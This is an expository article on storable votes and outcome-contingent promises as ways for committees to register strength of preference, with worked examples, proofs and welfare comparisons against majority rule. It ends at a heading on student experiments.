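# Storable votes and outcome-contingent promises: how committees can register strength of preference

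## What does a simple majority vote leave out?

Majority voting gives a mild preference the same weight as a passionate one. Economists study storable votes and outcome-contingent promises as remedies. Both let committee members register how strongly they feel about a decision as well as which side they are on. Under storable votes, each member has a stock of votes to spread over several yes-or-no decisions. An outcome-contingent promise is a binding promise to give another member a benefit only if the committee reaches a stated outcome.

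The typical setting is a committee that takes a series of decisions. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005), which proposed the scheme, uses the example of the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which meets regularly to decide whether to change interest rates. In each decision, the committee either passes a proposal or keeps the status quo. A member's valuation of a proposal is a number, positive if she favours it and negative if she opposes it, and the size of that number is her intensity. She receives a payoff equal to her intensity if the decision goes her way, and nothing otherwise. Payoffs add up over the series. The quota is the number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass, which under simple majority is three in a committee of five. A member is pivotal when her vote changes the result.

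Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, point out that majority voting treats all voters alike, favours neither option, responds to changes of opinion in either direction and gives nobody a reason to lie. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, recalls Kenneth May's 1952 proof that no other procedure for two options meets a short list of fairness conditions of this kind. The one drawback Casella and Gelman find is that how strongly voters feel has no effect on the result.

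### Three members against two

Suppose three members of a five-member committee want proposals 1, 2 and 3 to pass, with intensities 3, 2 and 1. The other two oppose all three, with intensities 1, 2 and 3. This example is scaled down from one in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008), which has the same intensities but 55 citizens against 45.

| Proposal | Each of 3 supporters | Each of 2 opponents | Total in favour | Total against |
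|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Under majority rule, all three proposals pass by three votes to two. Each supporter collects 6 points, so the majority has 18 and the minority has 0. If the committee had rejected proposal 3, the majority would have had 15 and the minority 6, for a total of 21. That total is the first best, the result of always choosing the option with the larger total valuation, and majority rule falls 3 points short of it. With a majority of 55 and a minority of 45, the loss is proportionally larger, with 330 points instead of 410.

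Casella and colleagues separate two complaints about this result. The first is that it is unfair. The two opponents are a systematic minority, a smaller group that disagrees with the larger group on every decision. They would keep losing however long the agenda was, and the committee would make the same decisions if they had no vote. The second complaint is that the result is inefficient, because the two groups differ in how much they care about a given proposal. A systematic minority with weak preferences on everything could complain about unfairness but not inefficiency.

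A higher quota does not help. If a proposal needed four yes votes, the two opponents could block everything. The total would fall from 18 to 12, with the majority getting nothing, and strength of preference would still not affect the outcome.

Some papers calculate these totals differently. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023), which analyses outcome-contingent promises, sets the value of the status quo at 0 for everyone. A proposal that passes gives each member her valuation, which is negative for an opponent. With this method, majority rule yields 18 − 12 = 6 in the five-member example, and rejecting proposal 3 yields 15 − 6 = 9. Both totals are lower than before by 12, the sum of the opponents' intensities, so the gap of 3 and the ranking of the outcomes stay the same.

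### Why the committee cannot simply ask

Having members report their intensities, and passing a proposal when the reports in favour add up to more than the reports against, would encourage exaggeration. On proposal 3, honest reports would total 3 in favour and 6 against, and the proposal would fail. But a supporter loses nothing by reporting 3 instead of the true 1, and if all three supporters do so, their total rises to 9 and the proposal passes. The opponents can exaggerate too. If the rules set a maximum report, everybody ends up reporting it, and the larger group wins, just as under majority rule.

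Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, reduce the problem to two people and one decision. Each person's valuation is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability and independently of the other's. The pair would like to choose the option with the larger total valuation and to toss a coin when the two sides balance. Suppose one person's valuation is 1 and the other reports honestly. If the first person reports 1, she gets the outcome she prefers whenever the other is also in favour, and half the time when the other's valuation is −1, so her chance of success is 5/8. If she reports 2, she always succeeds when the other's valuation is −1 and succeeds half the time when it is −2, which raises her chance to 7/8.

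So she and everyone else on her side report 2, and every opponent reports −2. The reports now carry no more information than a show of hands. Each person wins with probability 3/4 whatever her intensity, and expects a payoff of 18/16. If both reported honestly, each would expect 19/16, but neither has a reason to do so.

The conflict extends beyond this small case. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, argued that the features of a voting system that keep voters honest also tend to make its outcomes inefficient. One system he considers draws a single ballot at random and adopts its first choice, so nobody can gain by lying. But suppose two voters want opposite extremes, each worth 1 to the voter who wants it and 0 to the other, while both value a compromise at 0.9. The draw gives each voter an expected value of 0.5 and can never select the compromise,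 which both would much prefer to the draw.

### Two prices for influence

Members will exaggerate how strongly they feel if they lose nothing by doing so. Every remedy must therefore make a member who presses harder on one decision give up something she values. Casella and Gelman take this idea from markets, where prices show how much buyers want things because each buyer has a limited budget, and spending more on one good leaves less for the rest.

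Members could be required to give up influence over some decisions to gain more over others. In the five-member example, an opponent cares three times as much about proposal 3 as about proposal 1. If she can gain influence over proposal 3 only by losing some over proposal 1, she has good reason to make that trade, and she can no longer claim that everything is of the highest importance. Storable votes work this way. Casella notes that they also compensate the other members automatically, since a member who uses many votes on one decision leaves the others with more weight in the remaining ones.

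Second, a member can show how strongly she cares by giving other members a benefit. Rejecting proposal 3 leaves each of its three supporters worse off by 1 and each of its two opponents better off by 3. The opponents could therefore give up any total between 3 and 6, divide it evenly among the supporters, and leave all five members better off than under majority rule. The benefit can be money, but Lazrak and Zhang also count favours, amendments to a bill and the terms of a bankruptcy settlement. Whatever its form, it must be large enough that a member who only pretends to care would give up more than the decision is worth to her.

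### What adding up intensities assumes

The total of 21 is better than 18 only if a 3 means the same for every member, which is a strong assumption. If we multiply the supporters' intensities by three, as if they had been using a coarser scale, proposal 3 has 9 points in favour and 6 against, and the first best is now to pass everything, even though no member's own ranking of the proposals has changed.

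One answer is to compare the payoffs that a single person might receive. Ex ante welfare is the payoff a member expects before she learns her valuations. A member who did not yet know which of the five places she would occupy would expect 18/5 = 3.6 from majority rule and 21/5 = 4.2 from a procedure that rejected proposal 3, so she would choose the second out of self-interest. Casella and Gelman rely on this argument, reasoning that when a group writes its constitution, all voters are in the same position and each weighs only her own possible futures. How persuasive the argument is depends on whether members are actually in that position. A member who already knows that she belongs to the majority sees her payoff fall from 6 to 5, so she has no selfish reason to agree.

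If every member gets the same number of votes, the committee can rely on each member's own ranking of the issues instead of comparing strength of preference between people. A single yes-or-no decision gives her almost nothing to rank. If each member's preferred option counts as 1 and the other as 0, the numbers show only which option she prefers, and Casella and Gelman ask on what basis one side could then claim to care more. With several decisions, a member can compare each proposal with the others. In the five-member example, every member's intensities add up to 6, so the numbers can be read as shares of her total concern. Jackson and Sonnenschein describe this as a change in the question members answer. Instead of stating how much she cares, which she would overstate, a member states which decision she cares about more. With two decisions and only one claim of high intensity to make, answering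 honestly can be in her interest.

Equal budgets, however, give every member the same total influence even when some have more at stake than others. Suppose that the three proposals threatened the opponents' livelihoods, so that their true intensities were 10, 20 and 30. The first best would then be to reject all three. But the relative importance of each proposal to the opponents would be the same as before, so the way they used a fixed stock of votes could not reveal that they had more at stake.

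Promises can reveal such a difference, because a member with more at stake can offer more. But they also bring back a comparison between people in another form. Lazrak and Zhang add the benefits a member receives to that member's valuation and subtract the benefits the member gives, which in effect assumes that the recipient gains as much from a benefit as the provider loses by giving it.

### Earlier remedies

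In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock favoured exchange among voters as the remedy. Their tenth chapter, *Simple Majority Voting*, compares a man passionately opposed to a measure with another who mildly supports it. Majority voting counts them equally, though both could gain if the first could offer the second something for his support. Exchange changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, since an equally determined majority can match any offer. The sociologist James Coleman made a related case in 1966. Lazrak and Zhang cite both works for the view that trade lets voters express their preferences more precisely than a yes or no vote does. They contrast this view with Anthony Downs's 1957 objection that voters who trade can harm everybody else.

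Cumulative voting is an older way of giving voters a budget of votes. In a multi-seat election, each voter gets as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate or spread them over several. In December 1864, The Spectator's *Lump Voting* credited the scheme to "a Mr. Marshall" and thanked Earl Grey for bringing it to public attention. Droop's *On Methods of Electing Representatives* (1881) reports that the Cape Colony had already adopted it in 1853 and that English school board elections did so in 1870.

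Cumulative voting had its longest American trial in the Illinois House of Representatives. After the Civil War, Republicans dominated the north of the state and Democrats the south. In 1867, only five of the 25 House Democrats came from the north. A new constitution in 1870 gave each district three seats and each voter three votes, so that a local minority could put all its votes behind one candidate. According to Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*, 67 Democrats won seats in the first election under the new rule, 36 of them from the north. Over the following century, the two main parties' seats stayed roughly in proportion to their votes. But the parties also learned to nominate only three candidates between them for a district's three seats, which left voters with no choice in 55 percent of House contests between 1916 and 1934. Illinois voters abolished the system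 in November 1980.

Cumulative voting helps a minority win seats, but a minority with its fair share of seats can still lose every vote in the chamber. Casella and colleagues focus on those later votes.

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, doubted that vote budgets reveal how strongly voters feel. Casella lists his 1884 pamphlet *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* among the works on cumulative voting, though Dodgson mentioned the method only to dismiss it. He wrote that if each elector had four votes, most of the votes would arrive in lumps of four, much as if everyone had a single vote. He had reasoned the same way in 1873 about an election in which voters divide a fixed number of marks among the candidates. According to McLean, Dodgson expected each voter to give all their marks to a favourite, for fear that the others would do so.

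The objection is a good one for a contest between candidates, where a vote for a second choice may help defeat the first. Separate proposals do not compete in that way. An opponent who puts all her votes on proposal 3 has none left for proposals 1 and 2, so she will hold some back if she cares enough about those.

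## How do storable votes work, and how many votes should a member cast?

Casella designed storable votes with the European Union in mind. Majority voting would let the Union decide faster, but a country that kept losing on matters it considered fundamental might turn against integration. She wanted a rule that could give a country more weight when a vital interest was at risk, in return for less weight on other occasions.

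In her example of the European Central Bank's Governing Council, she assumes that members know the direction and size of a possible interest-rate change before they meet, so they only have to vote yes or no. When she wrote, each member had one vote. Voting rights have rotated since Lithuania adopted the euro in 2015 (ECB, *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council*, 2014). The Council now has 27 members and 21 votes. Its six Executive Board members always vote, and the 21 national governors take turns using the other 15 votes. Turns follow a fixed calendar, so a governor cannot give up a vote in a quiet month to have two in a month that matters more to her country. According to *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026), the Council works by consensus and usually decides by simple majority when it needs a formal vote.

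### The rules and their variants

In Casella's original version, every member receives one new vote at each meeting and can cast it or save it. A member who abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second, and if she abstains again, up to three at the third. The option with more votes wins. If there is a tie, the committee counts the preferences of members who cast no votes, and if that does not break it, the committee tosses a coin. When a member votes, she knows her valuation of the current proposal and how many votes everyone has left. She does not know the other members' valuations or her own future ones, only how likely the possible values are.

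Members can save votes but not borrow them. Casella rules out borrowing for practical reasons. The ban limits the damage from mistakes, makes the rules more credible, and prevents a member whose term is ending from using up her successor's votes. It matters little for the theory. With two members and two decisions, the committee could give each member both votes at the start. Each member would then cast either both or neither at the first meeting, and the outcomes would be the same as when members receive their votes one at a time.

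Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, use a version that guarantees each member some say in every decision. Each member has one regular vote for each decision, which she cannot move, and a stock of bonus votes, which she can add to any decision. With two decisions and two bonus votes, she can cast one, two or three votes on the first proposal and has three, two or one left for the second. Casella and colleagues use the same rule in their work on minorities.

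In all these versions, members decide one proposal at a time. Casella and Gelman adapt the scheme to several referenda on a single ballot, where voters see every proposal before using any votes. Each voter has a regular vote for each referendum and one bonus vote to place on any of them. The bonus vote can count for less than a regular vote. For example, regular votes might be green and bonus votes blue, with two blue votes needed to offset one green.

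In the five-member example, suppose all three proposals are on one ballot and each member puts a full-value bonus vote on the proposal she cares about most. The three supporters choose proposal 1 and the two opponents choose proposal 3.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Passes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Fails |

The committee reaches the first best of 21 points. But if one supporter expected this, she could move her bonus vote to proposal 3 and force a tie there, and proposal 1 would still pass five votes to two.

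Under the usual rules, a member uses up the votes she casts whether or not she gets her way. *Storable Votes with a Pay-as-You-Win Mechanism* describes another variant, in which the number of votes used up on a decision depends only on the votes for the winning option, and the committee redistributes those votes afterwards. The aim is to reduce the incentive to vote strategically.

### Two members and two decisions

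In the simplest case, two members meet twice under the original rule. At the second meeting, both cast all their remaining votes because there is no later meeting to save them for. Each member therefore only has to decide whether to cast or save the vote at the first meeting.

Each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the other. If both cast the same number of votes, a member gets her way with probability 3/4, because they agree half the time and she wins the coin toss in half of the remaining cases. If she casts more votes than the other member, she always gets her way. If she casts fewer, she gets her way only when they agree, which has probability 1/2. Her chances at the first meeting are therefore:

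| | The other member casts 0 | The other member casts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She casts 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| She casts 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Casting the vote adds 1/4 to a member's chance of success, whatever the other member does. If her intensity is v, the vote is worth v/4 to her now.

A saved vote raises her chance of getting her way at the second meeting by the same amount, 1/4. Having two votes instead of one takes that chance from 1/2 to 3/4 if the other member also saved, and from 3/4 to 1 if not. She does not yet know how strongly she will feel about the second proposal, so she uses the average intensity, m. She may also care less about later payoffs, so she multiplies them by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The saved vote is therefore worth δm/4, and she should cast her vote at the first meeting only if v is at least δm.

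Casella writes this cutpoint as 4δW, where W is the expected payoff from one decision under majority rule. Like Lazrak and Zhang, she sets the value of the status quo at 0. Suppose a member with intensity v gets her way with probability p, whichever side she is on. If she is in favour, her expected payoff is pv. If she is opposed, the proposal passes with probability 1 − p, so her expected payoff is −(1 − p)v. She is equally likely to be on either side, so her overall expected payoff is the average of the two, (p − 1/2)v. Under majority rule p is 3/4, so W is m/4 and 4δW equals δm.

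A member should therefore cast her vote if she cares more about this decision than she expects to care about the next one, after discounting. This holds however many votes she expects the other member to cast, because her vote adds 1/4 in every case. So the rule is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other member does, and the equilibrium is unique. The result depends on her not knowing which side the other member is on. If she knew they agreed, her vote would change nothing, and she would save it.

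### The uniform case

Suppose every valuation between −1 and 1 is equally likely and members do not discount the future (δ = 1). The average intensity is 1/2, so W is 1/8 and the cutpoint is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. Under majority rule, each member expects 1/8 from each decision, or 0.25 from the two.

With storable votes, each member casts her vote at the first meeting half the time. If her intensity is below 1/2, she saves her vote. Her chance of success is then 3/4 or 1/2, depending on what the other member does, for an average of 5/8. If her intensity is above 1/2, her chance is 1 or 3/4, for an average of 7/8. Intensities average 1/4 in the lower half of the range and 3/4 in the upper half. Her expected payoff from the first decision is therefore

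1/2 × 1/4 × (5/8 − 1/2) + 1/2 × 3/4 × (7/8 − 1/2) = 1/64 + 9/64 = 0.156.

At the second meeting, a member has the same number of votes as the other member half the time, and then expects W. A quarter of the time she has more votes and expects 2W, and a quarter of the time she has fewer and expects 0. Her average is W, or 0.125, which brings the total to 0.281.

In the first best, a proposal passes whenever the two valuations add up to more than 0. If one member's valuation is v, which can now be negative, the probability that the other's is high enough for the proposal to pass is (1 + v)/2, so the first member expects v(1 + v)/2, or v/2 + v²/2. Over the range from −1 to 1, v/2 averages 0 and v²/2 averages 1/6, so the first best is 1/6 per decision and 0.333 in total.

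| | First decision | Second decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Storable votes | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| First best | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

(Counting a member's intensity whenever she gets her way would add 0.5 to each total.)

Storable votes close three-eighths of the gap between majority rule and the first best, and the whole gain comes at the first meeting. At the second, members cast all their remaining votes even if they hardly care, so the number of votes they cast doesn't reflect how strongly they feel about that decision. The first meeting also falls short of the first best, because two opponents with intensities of 0.6 and 0.9 each cast one vote, and a coin toss decides between them.

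Bonus votes lead to nearly the same calculation. Casella and colleagues find that with two members, two decisions and two bonus votes each, a member should cast one vote if her intensity is below 1/2 and three if it is above, but never two. They calculate that this achieves 37 percent of the possible gain, which matches the three-eighths above. The share would rise to 44 percent if both members cast two votes whenever their intensity was in the middle third of the range, but this is not an equilibrium. When one member casts two votes, the other is certain to lose a disagreement with one vote and win it with three, so the other's choice between one and three matters more, but the member who casts two gets none of that benefit.

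Casella had noted the general problem in the 2002 working paper that first set out the scheme. A member who concentrates her votes changes the chance that everyone else's votes are pivotal. She has no reason to take this into account, so the outcome falls short of the first best.

A member can benefit from storable votes without choosing the best cutpoint. In the uniform case, Casella's general formula reduces to an expected payoff of 1/4 + α(1 − α)/8 for a member who uses the cutpoint α, whatever cutpoint the other member uses. Her gain over majority rule is largest at α = 1/2 and disappears only if she always casts her vote (α = 0) or always saves it (α = 1). At α = 0.3, she would still get 84 percent of the largest gain.

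### Why stronger preferences mean more votes

With more members or more meetings, the best number of votes to cast depends on the state of the game, meaning how many votes each member has left and how many decisions remain. But in any given state, a member never does better by casting fewer votes when they feel more strongly. Casella proves this by comparing two possible intensities of preference.

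In a given state, with the other members' strategies fixed, a member who casts x votes now has probability P(x) of getting her way, and C(x) is the discounted value she expects from all later decisions with her remaining votes. Let v be how strongly she feels about the current decision. Since future valuations are independent of present ones, C(x) does not depend on v. She therefore chooses x to maximize vP(x) + C(x).

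1. Suppose x votes are best at intensity v, and y votes are best at a higher intensity w.
2. Because x is best at v, vP(x) + C(x) ≥ vP(y) + C(y).
3. Because y is best at w, wP(y) + C(y) ≥ wP(x) + C(x).
4. Adding the two inequalities cancels the C terms and leaves (w − v)(P(y) − P(x)) ≥ 0.
5. Since w is greater than v, P(y) must be at least as large as P(x).

Extra votes never reduce a member's chance of success, so y is at least as large as x. The only possible exception is when the extra votes make no difference to the current decision, in which case she might as well save them. The proof does not depend on what the other members do, so it covers every best response, even to opponents who play badly. Economists call such strategies monotone.

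A member's intensity can take any value from 0 to 1, but she has only a limited number of votes. If the number she casts never falls as her intensity rises, it must go up in steps, and the intensities at which it goes up are the cutpoints. Two cutpoints can coincide, in which case she skips a number, as in the two-member game where she casts one vote or three but never two. In a committee of four with two decisions and two bonus votes, the cutpoints are 0.44 and 0.56, so a member casts two votes only in the narrow range between them. With two members, three decisions and three bonus votes, she casts one vote on the first proposal if her intensity is below 0.37, two if it is between 0.37 and 0.75, and three if it is higher, but never all four.

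Casella proves that an equilibrium in cutpoint strategies exists for any number of members and any fixed number of meetings. The argument works backwards from the last meeting, where everyone casts all remaining votes. Members at the second-to-last meeting can therefore predict what each choice will lead to and treat that meeting as a single game. A 1985 theorem by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber guarantees an equilibrium for games of this type. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting in turn.

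Storable votes may have more than one equilibrium. Consider three members with two decisions and two bonus votes each. If two of them always cast two votes, the third can affect the result only when those two disagree. Their votes then cancel out, and her regular vote is enough to decide. She gains nothing by moving her bonus votes, so everyone casting two votes every time is an equilibrium, with the same results as majority rule. Another equilibrium is for all three to cast one vote when their intensity is below 1/2 and three when it is above. Casella and colleagues show that both equilibria exist in any committee with an odd number of members and two decisions. A committee that switches from majority rule to storable votes could therefore see no change in its results, because each member expects the others to split their votes evenly.

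Even when the equilibrium is unique, as in the committee of four, the best cutpoint depends on what the other members do and can be hard to calculate. With three decisions and three bonus votes, a committee of six can arrive at the second decision in 4,096 different states. Casella and colleagues had students play the game for money to test whether people could cope. Of 36 students in the two-member, two-decision version, 35 cast more votes when they had more at stake, far more consistently than random choice would produce. But few used the correct cutpoint. The most common pattern was to cast one vote at low intensities, two at medium and three at high, although casting two is never the best choice in that game.

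### What the votes reveal

Members vote for the side they prefer. Voting against her own preference cannot help a member with the current decision. It could help her later only by misleading the others about what she will want then, and when valuations are independent over time, they cannot infer her future preferences from her current vote. A member whose vote cannot affect the outcome could vote either way without loss, so the formal result relies on the assumption that she does not choose an option that can never do better than sincere voting and might do worse.

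Independence of preferences over time is a strong assumption for a central bank. A governor whose economy is overheating this month will probably still want higher interest rates next month. Casella admits that the assumption is not ideal for her example. If preferences persisted, a member might have a reason to hide her own.

In a given state, casting more votes indicates a stronger preference, but the number of votes doesn't measure how strong the preference is. In the uniform two-member case, members with intensities of 0.51 and 1 both cast one vote at the first meeting, and those with 0.49 and 0 both cast none.

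Comparing the votes a member casts at different meetings can put her own issues in the wrong order. A member with an intensity of 0.4 at the first meeting and 0.1 at the second casts no votes on the first proposal and two on the second, because by then she has no later decision to save them for. How many votes she casts also depends on other members' stocks. Casella notes that against a single opponent with k votes, a member can never gain by casting more than k + 1, however strongly she feels, because k + 1 is enough to win.

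When all the proposals are on one ballot, members no longer have to plan for future votes. If the proposals are alike in how strongly people tend to feel about them, Casella and Gelman find a single equilibrium, in which each voter puts the bonus vote on the proposal she cares about most. If the proposals differ, her chance of being pivotal on each one also matters. In a large electorate, with a bonus vote worth the same as a regular one, that chance is roughly proportional to 1/√(1 + 3φ), where φ is the share of voters who use their bonus vote on that proposal. The more bonus votes a proposal attracts, the more its vote total can vary and the less likely any one vote is to decide it.

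In Casella and Gelman's example, intensities average 1/2 on the first of two referenda and 2/3 on the second, and 59 percent of voters put their bonus vote on the second. A voter should use hers on the first if her intensity there is at least 0.89 times her intensity on the second. A voter with intensities of 0.75 and 0.8 should therefore choose the first, even though she cares more about the second.

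Most people seem to follow the simpler rule of casting extra votes on their top issue. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, surveyed Californians about four propositions being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Respondents divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance, and 306 of them then placed a single bonus vote. About 74 percent of those 306 put it on the proposition they had given the most points. The others may have been thinking strategically or just inconsistent.

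To get honest reports of intensity, a committee could use a strategy-proof rule, under which honesty is a member's best choice whatever the others report. *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) shows that, without payments between members, such a rule can respond only to the relative size of a member's valuations. Like any equal budget of votes, it cannot register that one member has more at stake overall than another. If the rule must also adopt any option that every member prefers, it cannot take intensity into account at all.

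Storable votes respect unanimous preferences and respond to intensity, so they cannot be strategy-proof in this sense. As Hortala-Vallve notes, Casella avoids the impossibility by requiring only that a member's choice be the best one given what she expects from the others. The two-member game has a dominant strategy but is still consistent with the theorem, because a member does not know which side the other is on and sets her cutpoint by how strongly she expects to feel about the next decision.

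## When does storing votes leave members better off than majority rule?

In the two-member example with uniform intensities, storable votes raised each member's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.281. Casella proves that two members always gain in ex ante welfare, however often they meet, if the distribution of intensities is continuous and each member is equally likely to be on either side. The gain, as a proportion of the majority-rule payoff, never shrinks as the number of meetings increases. Larger committees do not always gain. For example, three members who meet only twice can do slightly worse with storable votes than with majority rule.

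### Why two members always gain

The main obstacle to a proof is that members can end up with unequal stocks of votes. A member who has used up most of her votes may face an opponent with more votes for several meetings, which cannot happen under majority rule. Casella handles this by pairing each unequal state with its opposite. If both members start with the same stock and follow the same strategy, each is as likely to enter a meeting with three votes against one as with one against three. Before the series begins, a member's expected payoff across the two states is therefore their average, and Casella only has to show that this average is at least W, the expected payoff from one decision under majority rule.

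Casella proves that it is by adding cutpoints one at a time. A shorter argument leads to the same result, counting a member's intensity as her payoff whenever she gets her way:

1. If the members agree, both get their way however many votes they cast.
2. If they disagree, exactly one of them wins, so their chances of winning add up to 1.
3. A member casts at least as many votes when she feels more strongly, so her chance of winning a disagreement never falls as her intensity rises. Her expected payoff is then at least her average chance of winning multiplied by her average intensity, m.
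4. The two expected payoffs therefore add up to at least m, which is what the members would get from a coin toss under majority rule.

The average over two opposite states is therefore never below W. At the second-to-last meeting, members with equal stocks of votes do strictly better than W, so the whole series is better than majority rule.

This argument does not depend on the exact cutpoints. A member with two votes could follow a rule of thumb, casting none if her intensity is in the lowest third of the range, one if it is in the middle third and two if it is in the highest. If both members use the same rule of this kind, both gain. If they use different ones, their combined payoff is still at least as high as under majority rule, but one of them may be worse off. Casella and colleagues prove the same results for the version with bonus votes.

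### Why three members can lose

When three members disagree, they split two to one. A win for the lone member raises the total payoff only if she cares more about the outcome than the other two combined.

This causes trouble at the last meeting, where everyone casts all remaining votes. Suppose that under the original rule, two members cast their votes at the first meeting and the third saved hers. She now has two votes and the others have one each. If both oppose her, the vote is tied and a coin toss decides. Otherwise she wins, so her chance of success is 7/8, while each of the others has a chance of 5/8. Under majority rule, all three would have a chance of 3/4 and an expected payoff of W. With the stored vote, she expects 3/2 W and the others expect 1/2 W each, for an average of 5/6 W.

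The average falls because the lone member can win without caring more than the others. She has an extra vote because she cared little about the previous decision, which is unrelated to how much she cares about this one. In every other state that can arise at the last meeting, no member can win alone, and the average is W. Storing votes can therefore only do harm at this meeting, so it leaves members better off overall only if they gain more at the first meeting than they lose here.

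With uniform intensities and no discounting, it does not. Solving Casella's equations for this case gives a cutpoint of about 0.36 at the first meeting and the following expected payoffs:

| | First meeting | Last meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |
| Storable votes | 0.1317 | 0.1158 | 0.2475 |

At the first meeting, the chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.63 for a member who saves her vote and rises only to 0.78 for a member who casts it. The committee still gains, because more members cast their votes than save them, and those who cast them care almost four times as much on average. But there is a 44 percent chance that exactly one member saves her vote, and the resulting loss at the last meeting is larger than the gain at the first.

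Members could avoid the loss if they chose their cutpoints together. In the bonus-vote version with three members and two proposals, Casella and colleagues find that the best joint plan is for each member to cast one vote on the first proposal if their intensity is below 0.5 and two if it is above, but never three. No member can then outvote the other two on the last proposal. Members would earn 97.9 percent of the first best, compared with 97.3 percent under majority rule. But a member who felt strongly about the first proposal would do better by casting all three votes, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

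If intensities are uniformly distributed, a committee of any size has a joint plan that beats majority rule. Members can cast equal numbers of votes until the last two decisions, then hold back one bonus vote on the second-to-last decision only if they hardly care about it.

### Odd and even committees

The number of members matters mainly because of how majority rule deals with ties. An even-sized committee can split equally, and a coin toss then ignores everyone's intensity. Storable votes produce fewer ties, because an even number of members need not cast an even number of votes. Casella and colleagues calculated expected earnings as a percentage of the first best for two proposals, two bonus votes and uniform intensities:

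| Members | Majority rule | Storable votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 96.3 or 96.7 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| 5 | 97.1 | 96.5 |
| 6 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| 7 | 97.2 | 96.9 |

(For odd-sized committees, the table leaves out the equilibrium that gives the same results as majority rule. With three members, two other equilibria give the two figures in the table.)

Storable votes yield between 96 and 97 percent in every committee with more than two members. Majority rule ranges more widely, from about 94 to 97 percent, so most of the difference between odd and even committees comes from variation in majority rule's results. As even-sized committees grow, equal splits become rarer and the gap between the two systems narrows.

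In odd-sized committees, majority rule is better than storing votes only when the committee is small. Compared with Casella's original rule over two meetings, it is better only with three or five members. Compared with the bonus-vote version, it is still slightly better with seven. In very large committees, the gain per member from storing votes is small because both rules come close to the first best. Even a random choice would, since the total intensities on the two sides are nearly equal relative to the size of the committee.

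### Longer series and rarer strong feelings

A longer series gives members more opportunities to move votes from decisions they care little about to ones that matter more to them. It also makes the last meeting, when they cast leftover votes however strongly they feel, a smaller part of the whole. But it also creates more situations in which members hold unequal numbers of votes. Casella calculated the net effect for three members and found that storable votes compare worst with majority rule when there are three meetings, then improve as the series gets longer. With uniformly distributed intensities, they still did worse than majority rule in the longest series she computed.

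Storable votes also work better when most intensities are close to zero and strong feelings are rare. A member can then give up influence over many decisions she cares little about and gain it where she has much more at stake. In Casella's calculations, if intensities are sufficiently concentrated near zero, three members gain from storable votes whatever the length of the series. With less concentration, they gain only if the series is long enough. If preferences are polarised, so that most members feel strongly for or against every proposal, a member who saves a vote gives up influence that is nearly as valuable to her as the influence she gains later.

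A long series also requires members to keep to the rule. As the end approaches, those with few votes left may want to renegotiate, but Casella assumes they cannot.

### A single bonus vote of limited weight

Leftover votes do harm because members have to use them on a final proposal they may hardly care about. Members can avoid this if they know all their own valuations before the first vote. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studies such a committee, in which each member has a regular vote for every proposal and a single bonus vote. If the order of proposals is fixed, there is always an equilibrium in which each member uses the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most.

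Whether this improves on majority rule depends on how many regular votes, B, the bonus vote counts for in a committee of n members. If n is even and B is less than 4/(n − 2), bonus votes matter only when the committee splits equally. (With two members, this is true for any B.) Bonus votes then settle some ties that a coin toss would otherwise decide, and every win for one half of the committee is a loss for the other half. A member's average chance of success over all the proposals therefore stays the same, but she always gains because her chance rises on the proposal she cares about most and falls on the others.

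In a committee with an odd number of members, n, bonus votes can change a result only by helping a minority. Casella considers bonus votes worth from 2/(n − 1) up to, but not including, 2/(n − 3) regular votes. With five members, each bonus vote is worth at least half a regular vote but less than a whole one. Two members who both use their bonus votes can then tie with or beat three who do not, but an advantage of only one bonus vote cannot change the result.

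Such a result disappoints three members to please two, so the two must care enough to make up for it. Both have used their bonus votes, so this is the top priority for each of them, while for the other three it is not. Let h be the average intensity a member feels about her top proposal, and l the average for her other proposals. The committee gains if

(n − 1)/2 × h > (n + 1)/2 × l.

With three proposals and uniform intensities, h is 3/4 and l is 3/8. In a committee of five, the minority's total intensity is 1.5 and the majority's is 1.125, so bonus votes raise welfare. In a committee of three, both totals are 0.75, so welfare is the same as under majority rule.

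Casella writes the condition in terms of the number of proposals, T, and the average intensity over all of them, m:

h/m > T(n + 1) / [T(n − 1) + 2].

As the committee grows, the right-hand side falls towards 1 and the condition becomes easier to meet. It is hardest to meet in a small odd-sized committee with polarised preferences, where a member's top proposal matters little more to her than the rest. The committee needs to know only its own size to choose the weight. But if the size is odd, whether the bonus vote helps still depends on the distribution of intensities.

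The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Casella also calculates results for a bonus vote worth a full regular vote, with three proposals and uniform intensities. It beats majority rule for every committee size from 2 to 21 except three, where the two are equal, even though a full vote is above her limit for most of these sizes. For large electorates voting on several referenda, Casella and Gelman find that some positive number of bonus votes always raises ex ante welfare, as long as supporters and opponents do not differ systematically.

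### Testing the predictions with students

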